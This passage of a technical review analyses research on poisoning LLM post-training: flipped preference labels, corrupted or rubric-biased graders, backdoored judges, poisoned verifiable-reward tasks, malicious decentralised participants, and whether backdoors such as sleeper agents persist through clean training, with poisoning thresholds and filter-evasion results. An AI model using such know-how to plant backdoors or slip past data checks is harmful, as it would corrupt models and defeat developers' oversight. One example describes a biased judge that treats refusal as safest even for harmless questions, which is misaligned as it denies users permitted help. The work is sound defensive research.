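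This could not happen in the two-answer case, where making water less likely always makes butter more likely. A real policy has a vast number of possible answers, and each pair directly lowers the probability of only one. Even if training raises the butter answer's probability a hundredfold, harmless answers outside the dataset may remain far more likely. SFT avoids this problem because each step raises the probability of the demonstrated token at the expense of every other token in the vocabulary.

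The experiment doesn't show that this is what happened. Wu and colleagues report how often the chosen response outranked the rejected one, but not whether the chosen response's probability rose or fell. They also measured the ranking on the training pairs but the behaviour on new prompts, so the models may have memorized preferences that did not generalize. Measuring the ranking on unseen pairs and tracking each response's probability separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

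The gap between 7–30% with DPO and 82–100% with SFT does not measure the difference between the two algorithms either, because the models and datasets also differed and each figure comes from a single run. The tasks differed too. In the closest SFT experiment, the model only had to label texts about AI as negative, which is much simpler than volunteering an opinion in conversation. Some attacks in the experiments by Fu and colleagues succeeded almost every time, so a low rate is not inherent to DPO.

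### What theory says about flipped labels

Yang and colleagues asked how many labels an attacker must flip to steer DPO to a chosen target policy. Their attacker can flip existing labels but can't change prompts or responses, and so can't add a trigger. They analysed log-linear policies, in which a fixed list of numbers $\psi(x,y)$ describes each response and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$ on those numbers:

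$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(\theta^\top\psi(x,y)\big),\qquad \|\psi(x,y)\|\le 1 .$$

They also added a penalty for moving the weights away from those of the reference policy, which gives the loss a single minimum.

Let $\Delta\psi=\psi(x,y_c)-\psi(x,y_r)$. Before a flip, the pair's contribution to the gradient of the loss is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Delta\psi$. Afterwards it is $\beta\,\sigma(m)\,\Delta\psi$. Since $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$, the flip changes the gradient by exactly

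$$\beta\,\Delta\psi,$$

whatever the current weights are. The effects of several flips therefore add up like arrows. To make the target policy the outcome of training, the attacker needs a set of flips whose arrows cancel $g$, the gradient of the clean loss at the target.

No arrow is longer than $2\beta$, so the number of flips $k$ must satisfy

$$k\ge\frac{\|g\|-\varepsilon}{2\beta},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error that the attacker will accept in the gradient. Yang and colleagues also derive conditions under which no set of $k$ flips can bring the gradient error below $\varepsilon$. These conditions are easier to meet when the arrows are short and point in many different directions. Passing such a test protects against one target policy and says nothing about others, while failing it does not prove that an attack exists.

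In the dispute over count and fraction, the bound implies that the fraction matters for label flips without a trigger, as it did in the simple calculation for demonstrations. The loss is a sum over all pairs, so if a developer collected ten times as many honest pairs with the same mix of prompts and preferences, the part of $g$ that comes from the data would be ten times as large. The minimum number of flips would also grow tenfold, apart from the effect of the penalty on the weights. According to Yang and colleagues, earlier theoretical work by Nika and colleagues likewise found that an attacker who adds new pairs needs a number proportional to the size of the original dataset.

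The bound treats $g$ as fixed, but the part of $g$ that comes from the data contains a factor of $\beta$, which cancels much of the effect of the $\beta$ in the bound's denominator. The bound therefore does not necessarily contradict the finding that a smaller $\beta$ strengthens the attack.

The experiments were small. One used 50 pairs from a public dataset, and its target was the policy produced by flipping 7 randomly chosen preference labels. The two search algorithms recovered all 7 flips, and retraining on the altered labels moved the policy away from the clean one. But the target was certain to be reachable because it was built from a known set of flips, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could reach an arbitrary harmful policy.

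For a neural network, flipping a label still changes the gradient by an exact amount, but that amount depends on the current parameters. The loss may also have many minima, so making the target a stationary point doesn't guarantee that training will end there. Yang and colleagues prove a similar identity for reward models. If the reward is linear in fixed features, each flipped label again shifts the gradient by a constant. They offer no guarantee about the final policy in that case, because reinforcement learning still has to turn the altered reward into behaviour.

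## Corrupted graders and poisoned tasks with verifiable rewards

Like DPO, reinforcement learning with a grader uses no reward model, but it still trains the policy on its own responses, which DPO does not.

When an attacker corrupts a grader, the corruption does not have to survive the training of a reward model. The grader applies its bias in full to every new response, so an insider who edits its instructions may not need any poisoned examples.

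Let $r_i$ be the score that an honest grader would give response $i$, and $b_i$ the bias that the corruption adds. Under GRPO, the response's advantage is then

$$\hat A_i=\frac{(r_i+b_i)-\operatorname{mean}(r+b)}{\operatorname{std}(r+b)}.$$

A bias that is the same for every response to the prompt cancels out, so the corruption has to favour some responses over others. Suppose the policy writes 16 equally good answers to the burn question, and one recommends a brand of ointment that the corrupted grader favours. That answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, whether the bonus is 0.1 points or 1 point. If the honest scores instead vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, a bonus of 0.1 adds only about 0.2 to the advantage. If none of the answers mentions the brand, the bias has no effect.

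### A grader with a second goal

In *Insider Training* (2025), Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested what an insider could do with a corrupted grader. The paper, from the London research programme LASR Labs, has not yet been peer reviewed. They used GRPO to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter Google model, to give shorter answers. One grader rewarded brevity by counting words. A second, a language model, scored each answer from −1 to 1 by how favourably it described a target, either the United Kingdom or turkeys (the bird). A third rewarded coherent writing.

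The team also changed the prompts. They started with 500 from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset in which 2.2% of samples mention the UK and 0.1% mention turkeys. A random 500 would therefore include about 11 that mention the UK and probably none that mention turkeys, leaving the second grader little to reward. In different runs, they replaced 25% to 100% of the prompts with ones that invited discussion of the target.

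For comparison, the researchers ran a supervised attack with up to 10,000 demonstrations. Gemma wrote short answers while instructed to love the target, and they deleted every answer that openly referred to the target. The attack relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference from text that seems unrelated to that preference.

Two tests measured the result. In the mentions test, the model named its favourite country or animal in one word, and the untrained model never chose the target. In the comparisons test, the model chose between the target and an alternative, and the untrained model picked the target about 20% of the time. Draganov and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model chose the target at least 20% of the time in the mentions test or 40% in the comparisons test.

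The reinforcement attack succeeded with 25% of the prompts altered (125 prompts), while the supervised attack needed 75% of the demonstrations poisoned. By step 120, both attacks had raised the rate at which the model favoured the target in comparisons above 40%, for both turkeys and the UK. The rate at which it named the target as its favourite rose only in the reinforcement attack for turkeys and the supervised attack for the UK.

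The 25% and 75% figures are not comparable amounts of poisoning, because the 25% figure counts only altered prompts. The corrupted grader also scored every response in the attack, and the listed settings imply about 61,000 responses in 120 steps. None of the main attacks separates the grader's effect from that of the altered prompts.

The supervised attack was also harder because its demonstrations could not mention the target, whereas the altered prompts in the reinforcement attack were openly about British or turkey-related subjects. Shu and colleagues had made models promote a brand by poisoning 1% to 10% of the data with overt demonstrations. The timing of the comparison also favoured reinforcement learning, because after 120 steps the supervised run had covered about 7,900 examples, less than one full pass, and its effect was still growing.

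The experiment shows that one set of rewards can train a model for an ordinary purpose and an unrelated preference at the same time. It is less informative about secrecy, because the second grader's instructions named the target and anyone who read them would have found the attack. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, also fell by 10 to 15 points in all the attacks, although Draganov and colleagues had tried to preserve general ability. Training for brevity may have caused part of the drop.

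### What checks on the dataset caught

Draganov and colleagues then tried to stop the attacks by filtering the data before training. One filter used GPT-5-mini to look for suspicious themes, another looked for unusually frequent words, and a third for clusters of prompts with similar meanings. As a control, they removed 10% of the data at random. The table gives the share of poisoned items each method removed, with the poison level in brackets.

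| Method | SFT, turkeys (100%) | SFT, UK (100%) | RL, turkeys (25%) | RL, UK, new prompts (25%) | RL, UK, Alpaca prompts (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10% | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| Language model | 4% | 10% | 19% | 7% | 23% |
| Word frequency | 2% | 6% | 32% | 11% | 6% |
| Similar meaning | 16% | 7% | 68% | 6% | 11% |

They conclude that the defences worked better against the reinforcement attack than against the supervised ones. After filtering, the reinforcement attack's comparisons score fell in nearly every case, while the supervised attacks still worked.

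The results support that conclusion only for turkeys. In that case, the filter for similar meanings removed 68% of the altered prompts and almost no clean ones, which cut the altered share from 25% to about 10%. The filters also reduced the attack's effect more than random removal did.

For the UK, random removal worked about as well as the word and meaning filters. The model trained on the newly written UK prompts chose the UK in 31% of comparisons after random removal, 31% after the word filter and 37% after the meaning filter. Yet random removal had left the altered share slightly higher than before, at about 26%, so it should not have weakened the attack. Draganov and colleagues acknowledge that the drop may be due to chance in reinforcement learning. The language-model filter reduced the UK's share of comparisons to 14%, but it had caught only 7% of the altered prompts, no more than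 random removal. With the Alpaca prompts, the share after this filter was also 14%, but that model's MMLU-Pro score had collapsed to 19%.

The supervised attacks were a poor test of filtering because every demonstration in them was poisoned, so any data left after filtering would be poisoned too. A fair comparison would start from the same mixture of clean and poisoned items in both kinds of training.

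The filters also had trouble distinguishing poison from legitimate data on an unusual subject. The team applied them to an unpoisoned set of harmful prompts, like those developers use to teach refusal. A word filter calibrated to flag 10% of unpoisoned data flagged 77.6% of this set.

### Small changes to a rubric

An insider could bias a grader less obviously by making a plausible revision to its existing rubric. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, studied this with language-model judges, which read a rubric and pick the better of two responses. Developers usually validate such a judge by measuring how often it agrees with human labels on a benchmark. The researchers searched automatically for rubrics that lowered this agreement on a different target dataset without lowering it on the benchmark.

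Their search used Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, as the judge. The table shows its agreement with the human labels. The last column comes from rubrics they tuned only to do well on the benchmark, without trying to harm performance elsewhere.

| Data | Benchmark, original → biased rubric | Target, original → biased rubric | Target, tuned on benchmark only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Real | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% | 60.4% |
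| Helpfulness, Ultra-Creative | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% | 58.2% |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF-RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% | 85.0% |
| Harmlessness, Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% | 65.1% |

The largest fall in agreement was 27.9 points, so the new rubric wording changed at least 27.9% of the judge's verdicts on that target. To change the same share of labels by hand in Rando and Tramèr's dataset, annotators would have to flip almost 12,000. The same rubric also lowered the agreement of two other judges by 19 and 22 points, although the search had not used them.

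Some of the damage occurred without an attacker. On Anthropic-SafeRLHF, honest tuning on the benchmark accounted for 4.7 of the 7.1 points lost. On Ultra-Real, random rewriting without any feedback accounted for 4.7 of the 9.5 points lost. An insider's edit could therefore look like an ordinary mistake. On SafeRLHF-RMB, however, honest tuning improved agreement, and random rewriting lowered it by only 2.4 points.

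In blind comparisons of the rubrics, human raters and two language models preferred the biased versions to the originals. Each rater made only 30 comparisons per rubric, but the result suggests that reading a rubric for quality would not expose the bias. Among other safeguards, requiring good results on a second benchmark reduced the Ultra-Real fall from 9.5 to 4.3 points but left the 27.9-point fall unchanged. A majority vote of three judges reduced the falls by at most 3.7 points.

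The search optimized for disagreement with people, so the biased judges did not adopt a goal chosen by the attacker. In the examples Ding and colleagues analyse, one rubric came to favour very short answers and another treated refusal as the safest response, even to harmless questions. The judges' agreement of 52% to 55% is close to chance, whereas Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models came close to a full reversal on triggered pairs.

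Policies trained on the judge's labels also learned the bias. The team used DPO to train Llama-3-8B on labels from the original and biased rubrics, then had another model compare the resulting policies. On the target data, the comparing model preferred the policy trained with the biased rubric in 40.2% of helpfulness comparisons and 41.7% of harmlessness comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. When trained on benchmark data alone, the biased policy won only 33.7% of harmlessness comparisons on the benchmark data, even though the judge had scored well on that benchmark.

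*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Lim and colleagues (2026), calls such bias irreversible because replacing the rubric does not change a model already trained on its labels. However, further training with a sound rubric might still correct the model. Ding and colleagues trained only on stored pairs. In on-policy training, a biased rubric would score new responses throughout, but the size of the resulting change would depend on the responses the policy generates.

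### Judges with a backdoor

Some developers use judges fine-tuned for scoring, and an attacker can also poison the data used to train them. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 100,000 examples to score responses from 1 to 5. With 1% of the examples poisoned, the average score for responses containing a trigger rose from about 1.4 to 4.6, and 81% of them received the top score.

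The result depended on what the attacker could control. With 10% poison and a rare word as the trigger, an attacker who could only add the trigger to responses that already had top scores raised the average score to 2.3. An attacker who could also change labels but not pick the examples raised it to 3.0, and one who controlled everything raised it to 4.9. The 1% result comes from the strongest of these attackers, who is closer to an insider than to an outside annotator.

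Tong and colleagues tested the judge on responses to 80 prompts and did not train a policy against it. They had also trained the model under evaluation to include the trigger in every response. Without that training, a policy in reinforcement learning would seldom write a rare trigger word, so the backdoor's effect would be diluted like that of any other reward for a rare response.

Putting the trigger in the prompt would avoid that problem, and in one test a trigger in the instruction raised the average score from 1.5 to 3.8. But if a judge gives every response to a prompt the same inflated score, GRPO subtracts that score out and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. To steer the policy, the backdoor would have to change which response scores highest, so a high rate of inflated scores does not show that a judge would corrupt a policy.

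The backdoor was also easy to remove. Averaging the weights of two poisoned judges, one trained to give scores and the other to compare pairs, reduced the rate of top scores from 94% to zero. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary responses rose from 45% to 54%.

### Poisoned tasks with an honest verifier

Guo and colleagues poisoned the tasks used with verifiable rewards, which appear safer because a program checks the answer. They left that program unchanged. Each poisoned task made the reward depend on complying with a harmful request, so a response that refused received no reward. They added 200 of these tasks to ordinary training sets and trained with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt.

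The table shows how often five models gave harmful answers to requests with the trigger, for the version of the attack that used mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | Clean tasks only | Poisoned tasks only | Clean and poisoned tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 73.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 60.5% | 64.3% |
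| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 71.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 74.0% | 75.7% |

Ordinary tests would have shown little sign of the attack. Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.0% on mathematics after the mixed training and 64.7% after clean training. On safety tests without the trigger, it scored 33.2% after the mixed training and 33.5% after clean training. The attack also worked on a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where harmful answers rose from 22.5% to 84.2%.

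The percentages overstate how often a single answer was harmful, because Guo and colleagues sampled eight answers to each request and counted a success if any was harmful. If every request were equally difficult and the samples independent, 13.9% would correspond to about 2% of individual answers and 67.1% to about 13%. Requests differ in difficulty, so the true averages are probably higher. The increase is also large in another analysis in the paper, where the mean of the distribution of harmful behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.05 before the attack to 0.35 after it.

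The policy already produced some harmful answers before training, which helps explain why on-policy training did not prevent the attack. On one benchmark, adding the trigger raised the untrained model's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 18%. During training, harmful answers became steadily more common and the spread of rewards on the poisoned tasks narrowed, as expected from policy-gradient training when a rewarded response is uncommon but not absent. Training also made five passes over the 200 poisoned tasks, with eight responses per task in each pass, so the verifier scored 8,000 responses to them.

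#### Whether dataset size matters

Guo and colleagues claim that 200 poisoned tasks are enough regardless of the size of the training set. The three sets they describe contain 8,000 mathematics problems, 10,000 programming problems and 13,000 science questions, so the poison made up 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.5% of the combined data. The largest set was only 1.6 times the size of the smallest, whereas Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean fine-tuning data a hundredfold.

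For Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate fell as the sets grew, from 67.1% with mathematics to 64.3% with programming and 61.9% with science. Dilution by clean data probably did not cause the drop, because the rates fell similarly, from 66.5% to 61.7% and 60.2%, when the model was trained on the poisoned tasks alone. The kind of task probably mattered more than the number of clean tasks.

Those runs without clean data are the better evidence for the claim. Across the five models and three kinds of task, adding thousands of clean tasks raised the success rate in 14 of 15 cases and lowered it by 0.6 points in the other. The listed batch size of 256 exceeds the whole poisoned set, so the runs on poison alone presumably used different settings, which makes them an imperfect control. The results support a near-constant count of poisoned tasks for up to 13,000 clean tasks that do not reward refusals. They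 don't show what would happen with a million clean tasks, or with clean safety training in the mixture.

#### Comparison with demonstrations

Guo and colleagues also planted backdoors in Qwen2.5-3B by SFT. With 50 poisoned demonstrations, the model gave harmful answers to 67.4% of triggered requests, about the same as the 68.9% from 200 poisoned tasks in this comparison. SFT therefore needed about a quarter as many poisoned examples for a similar effect. A version of Rando and Tramèr's attack, which used a poisoned reward model and PPO, worked least well.

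The order changed on a different kind of harmful task, involving software agents and code. The rate on these tasks was 81.9% after reinforcement learning and 38.9% after SFT on 200 demonstrations, compared with 21.7% for the original model. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to SFT memorizing particular prompt-response pairs and reinforcement learning amplifying varied harmful behaviour that the model already has.

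The triggers may explain part of the difference. The SFT backdoor used a single word, whereas the reinforcement learning backdoor used a long instruction that by itself made harmful answers more likely. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the long trigger is easier to detect. All the runs in this comparison used only poisoned data, so they can't show how clean data affects each method.

### Responses from other machines

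In decentralised GRPO, several computers generate responses to the training prompts, share them and update their own copies of the policy. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, considered a malicious participant who contributes correct solutions with unwanted text added. The reward depends only on the final answer and its format, so these responses receive the full reward. GRPO then gives every token in a response the same advantage, including the unwanted ones.

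The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters and let the attacker supply 25% of the responses. Honest participants' models learned to insert an arbitrary phrase in nearly 100% of their responses within 40 iterations. A planted arithmetic error reached about 90%, and an unwanted code library reached just over 50%. When every participant answered the same prompts, the attack failed if the malicious share was very low. A KL penalty gave little protection.

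This attack succeeds because the policy trains on some responses it did not generate, so the attacker's text enters the update however unlikely the policy was to produce it, much as a demonstration would. One defence restores a limit on unlikely text by having each participant check whether every token in an incoming response was among the 50 most likely under its own model at that point. This stopped the inserted phrase and the code library, but not the arithmetic error, which contained only plausible tokens. It also failed against an attack that made answers longer, because the attacker had picked the longest correct responses that the model generated.

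A language-model judge that rejected suspicious responses also stopped the phrase and the library. The arithmetic error spread until about iteration 50 and then faded. The judge did not stop the longer answers, which were correct and contained nothing malicious.

### Resistance to poisoning, or a different route

The attack by Guo and colleagues is the clearest evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning resists poisoning. 200 tasks were enough, even though the policy wrote its own responses and the verifier worked as intended. Sanderson and colleagues credit rule-based scoring with making GRPO robust, but it gave no protection here because the poison was in the tasks. Reinforcement learning may still need more poison than SFT, since 50 demonstrations had a similar effect on the requests closest to the training data.

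Draganov and colleagues show that a corrupted reward can change a policy through its own samples, despite a KL penalty. But their attacker controlled the grader completely and supplied prompts that brought up the target. Dilution should be weak under these conditions, so the experiment is compatible with the high thresholds for false labels and can't be compared with them as a percentage.

The remaining attacks mostly change what the attacker controls. Blagoev and colleagues let the attacker control the responses, which removes the feature of on-policy training that causes dilution. Ding and colleagues used one edited document instead of thousands of false labels, but the policy then learned from stored pairs. Tong and colleagues corrupted a judge but did not train any policy against it.

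None of these experiments combines a subtly biased rubric, unaltered prompts and a policy that learns only from its own responses, the conditions that would matter most for an insider. Ding and colleagues' rubrics would be a natural starting point for such an experiment, because some favour short answers or refusals, which a policy already produces often enough for a grader to reward.

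## The same attack at different training stages

Most comparisons so far have been between one team's poisoned demonstrations and another team's poisoned labels, and the teams used different models, goals and tests. Sanderson and colleagues come closest to a comparison on equal terms. They planted the same kind of backdoor in the SFT data, the DPO pairs and the reward model's training pairs for the same models, first separately and then together.

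### Models, data and measures

The models were Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. The SFT data contained 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. To poison it, the researchers added a trigger phrase to some of the harmful requests and replaced their refusals with compliant answers. For DPO and the reward model, they used the same Anthropic harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr, added the trigger to randomly chosen prompts and swapped their labels. They then reused those prompts for PPO.

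The researchers gave each finished model 250 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and read the answers. Because a bare offer to help counted as compliance, they also scored the answers with an unpoisoned reward model, which tends to give lower scores to answers with more harmful detail.

The conditions still favoured the SFT attack. The test requests came from the same collection as the SFT refusals, while the preference pairs came from a different one. The poisoned demonstrations showed full compliance, but swapping labels only promotes whichever response an annotator had rejected. In one published example, the promoted response is only a remark that the question is very serious. PPO also trained a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights, and it used a KL coefficient of 0.3. In the earlier butter example, that coefficient would raise the necessary reward gap to about 2.1 points.

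### Poison at a single stage

| Poisoned data | Later training | Stated share | Approximate count | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 2% of refusals | 90 demonstrations | Over 90% |
| SFT | Clean DPO | Up to 4% of refusals | Up to 180 demonstrations | 0% |
| SFT | Clean PPO | 2% of refusals | 90 demonstrations | Near zero |
| DPO | None | 1.5% of pairs | 640 pairs | 92.8% |
| DPO | None | 2% of pairs | 850 pairs | 100% |
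| Reward model and PPO | None | 5% of pairs | 2,100 pairs | Near zero |

The 90 demonstrations are 0.37% of the SFT data. The paper doesn't give the size of the preference dataset, so the counts of pairs are estimates, calculated as if it were the same size as Rando and Tramèr's set of about 42,500.

Before any further training, 90 poisoned demonstrations worked about as well as 640 poisoned preference pairs used in DPO, while an attack that used 2,100 false labels to train a reward model failed. The SFT backdoor needed the fewest poisoned examples but was also the least durable. Clean DPO or clean PPO brought its success rate close to zero at every model size.

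It is unclear which model produced the last row. The caption attributes both the DPO and the PPO results to Qwen 1.7B, but it is probably wrong about PPO. The combination of SFT and reward-model poison largely succeeds in the PPO results, while the text describes Qwen 1.7B as entirely resistant to that combination. In a separate grid of reward scores for Llama 8B, triggered and untriggered answers differ only when both datasets contain poison, which supports the same conclusion as the disputed PPO results.

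Qwen 1.7B also provides the cleanest comparison between DPO and PPO. DPO planted the backdoor with 2% of the pairs poisoned. PPO had no visible effect on the model's reward scores, even with 10% of the pairs poisoned (about 4,250) and 90 poisoned demonstrations in SFT. Pathmanathan and colleagues had suspected that PPO was more robust but did not test it. This result supports their suspicion for one small model, subject to the differences in training method described above.

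The clean PPO prompts contained no trigger, so nothing in that stage directly corrected the backdoor. Training on ordinary harmful requests must have also changed the answers to requests with the trigger. This is indirect evidence that clean prompts interfere with a triggered behaviour, which may be one reason Rando and Tramèr needed so many false labels.

### Poison at two stages

Sanderson and colleagues compare several ways to divide a fixed poisoning budget of 1.5% between SFT and DPO. They calculate the total by adding the two percentages, but one percentage point is 45 demonstrations in SFT and about 425 preference pairs in DPO, so the sum does not measure how much data the attacker corrupted.

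Poisoning 1.5% of the DPO pairs alone, or about 640, gave a success rate of 92.8%. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs gave 100% with only about 450 corrupted examples in total, so splitting the poison looks even better in counts than in percentages. The paper also reports that a "greater total budget", 2% of the refusals and 0.5% of the pairs, reached only 60.8%. That attack used the fewest corrupted examples of the three, about 300, so its lower success rate is not surprising.

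The combined effect was more than additive, although the researchers call the two contributions additive. SFT poison alone had no effect after clean DPO, and DPO poison alone at 1% fell short of 100%, but together they reached 100%.

With PPO, poisoning either dataset alone was not enough. On Llama 8B, poisoning 5% of the reward model's pairs clearly separated the scores of triggered and untriggered answers when as few as 0.5% of the SFT refusals (about 22 demonstrations) were also poisoned. One would expect this from on-policy training. With 90 poisoned demonstrations, the policy already complied with over 90% of triggered requests when PPO began, so the reward only had to keep the behaviour from fading. The KL penalty also helped the attacker by discouraging the policy from moving away from the poisoned SFT model.

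The near-zero result for poisoning the reward model alone conflicts with Rando and Tramèr's statement that their attack also works with clean SFT data. The two teams used different models and measures of success, and neither paper resolves the conflict.

The paper's strongest results come from runs in which every stage used the same trigger, although it presents its findings as a warning about several independent attackers. In a separate test on Llama, the researchers gave each stage its own trigger, poisoning 1% of the refusals and either 1% of the DPO pairs or 3% of the reward model's pairs. In the DPO version, the unpoisoned reward model gave average scores of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Both triggers together had about the same effect as the DPO trigger alone. In the PPO version, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the reward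 model's trigger had almost none.

The lower dose of reward-model poison could explain part of that failure. But using separate triggers also removes the advantage of poisoning both stages, because demonstrations with one trigger do little to make harmful answers likely after a different trigger. The threat therefore comes mainly from one attacker with access to both datasets, or from attackers who agree on a trigger.

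### A clean stage in between

The researchers also trained Llama 8B and Qwen 8B with SFT, DPO and PPO in sequence, poisoning 5% of the reward model's pairs each time. When the SFT data was poisoned but DPO was clean, the backdoor largely disappeared before PPO, and the poisoned reward did not bring it back. Backdoors planted during DPO, or during both SFT and DPO, lasted into PPO.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without removing it. Their main evidence is that attack success is high when the later stage is poisoned too. However, those runs contained no clean preference training, so the backdoor had never been deactivated. Only the three-stage runs had a poisoned stage after a clean one, and in those the backdoor did not return. This suggests that clean preference training removes the backdoor, although a poisoned reward is a weak test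 for a dormant backdoor because it can reinforce only behaviour that the policy samples.

DPO on clean data doesn't remove every backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* studies a backdoor that makes a software agent run a malicious command. When 0.1% of the pretraining corpus (about 500,000 documents) was poisoned and the trigger was ordinary text, a 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on 92.0% of triggered prompts after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO, again with 32 attempts allowed per prompt. All three stages used clean data. With the rare trigger that gave the 20% figure earlier, the rate after GRPO averaged 10.5% over three runs.

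### Sleeper Agents and a replication

The best-known evidence that backdoors can outlast safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained Claude models to misbehave after a trigger, then tried and failed to remove the behaviour with SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalize it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, note that in one configuration the model inserted vulnerable code slightly more often after PPO. Hubinger and colleagues thought this increase might reflect noise or improved ability.

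*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model repeat a hostile phrase instead of answering, and at first every model did so on all triggered prompts. The team then fine-tuned each model on ordinary instructions without the trigger, using normal responses in one version and pirate-style responses in the other. The team tried the pirate style because of results in other projects, and suspects that it works by carrying over to triggered prompts, where it displaces the hostile phrase.

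| Model | Reasoning distillation | Optimizer | Triggered examples | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 235,000 | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 235,000 | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 235,000 | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 222,000 | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 50,000 | Still present | Still present |

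"Reasoning distillation" means that a model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the ordinary answers in the backdoor's training data, and the team deleted the scratchpad text before training. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, since each question appeared once with it and once without.

Whether a backdoor persisted depended on details that other researchers might not report. Tripling the learning rate of the pirate training cut the number of steps needed to remove the backdoor from Llama 70B more than tenfold. The team used higher learning rates than usual and saw a fairly substantial loss of other abilities, which they think further training could mostly restore. In the 8B model with the most persistent backdoor, even training all the weights at a higher learning rate only halved how often the hostile phrase appeared, and it lowered the mathematics score by more than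 20%.

### Possible reasons for the difference

In *Sleeper Agents* and its replication, many backdoors outlasted clean training, but Sanderson and colleagues' backdoors did not. Two other projects help narrow down why. Zhan and colleagues trained software agents to upload private credentials when a trigger appeared, then applied clean SFT and GRPO. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining corpus, then applied clean SFT and DPO. Their four attacks made models produce gibberish, repeat a private prompt, comply with harmful requests, or favour a chosen product or false fact.

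**The number of poisoned examples.** Backdoors seem to be more durable when they are trained on more poisoned examples. Sanderson and colleagues used 90 demonstrations in their PPO experiments, Zhan and colleagues used 2,345, and the replication used 50,000 to 235,000 triggered examples. Clean SFT lowered the success rate of Zhan and colleagues' attack from 100% to between 7% and 20%. In the replication, stopping the backdoor's training earlier generally made it easier to remove from Llama 70B. But the number of examples can't be the whole explanation, since the model with the most persistent backdoor in the replication had seen the fewest triggered examples.

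**Model size.** The evidence on whether larger models retain backdoors better is mixed. Clean training removed the backdoor from all four models that Sanderson and colleagues tried, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In the replication, the backdoor persisted more in the 8B models than in the 70B ones. Zhan and colleagues found rates of 8%, 20% and 7% after clean SFT for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports rates after GRPO that rise with size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The larger models may simply have learned the backdoor better in the first place, but the tests could not show how much each had learned before SFT because the base models didn't yet know the chat format.

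Hubinger and colleagues found that reasoning distillation made backdoors more persistent, but the replication found the opposite. The original comparison may have been uneven, because its distilled data seems to have contained more copies of the hostile phrase. Two models in the replication kept their backdoors without distillation, so the lack of distillation can't explain why the backdoors of Sanderson and colleagues disappeared.

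Later training can remove a backdoor even when the developer doesn't know the trigger and so can't correct the behaviour directly. The clean stages in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments contained no trigger, and the backdoor still disappeared. The replication also left the trigger out, with mixed results. The trigger's absence matters less than what happens when it does appear. In the combined attacks, triggered prompts came with false labels, which preserved the backdoor.

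A backdoor should fade faster when later clean training teaches the opposite behaviour on similar prompts. Three of the four pretraining attacks by Zhang and colleagues lasted through SFT and DPO. The one that failed aimed to make the model comply with harmful requests, the behaviour that safety training targets. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor had the same goal and also did not last. The malicious-command backdoor, by contrast, went through DPO on harmlessness data unrelated to running commands.

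Souly and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They used 90 or 180 poisoned examples to teach GPT-3.5-turbo the switch to German. Further training on 100 German questions with English answers then cut the attack success rate to below 30%. Unrelated training can also weaken the attack, but far more slowly. When they poisoned Llama 8B at the start of fine-tuning and then trained it on harmless data, the success rate approached zero after 100,000 examples.

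The training method also seems to matter. After clean SFT had weakened Zhan and colleagues' backdoor, 150 steps of GRPO on software tasks left it almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8% for the three model sizes. In another test with the largest model, the rate rose from 6% to 12%, but that is only six more prompts out of 100, and the researchers do not know whether the rise would happen again. Shenfeld and colleagues found that on-policy training disturbs existing abilities less than SFT does, and this may also apply to planted behaviours. Sanderson and colleagues did remove a backdoor with clean PPO, but their training prompts were harmful requests much like the triggered ones.

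### Removed or dormant

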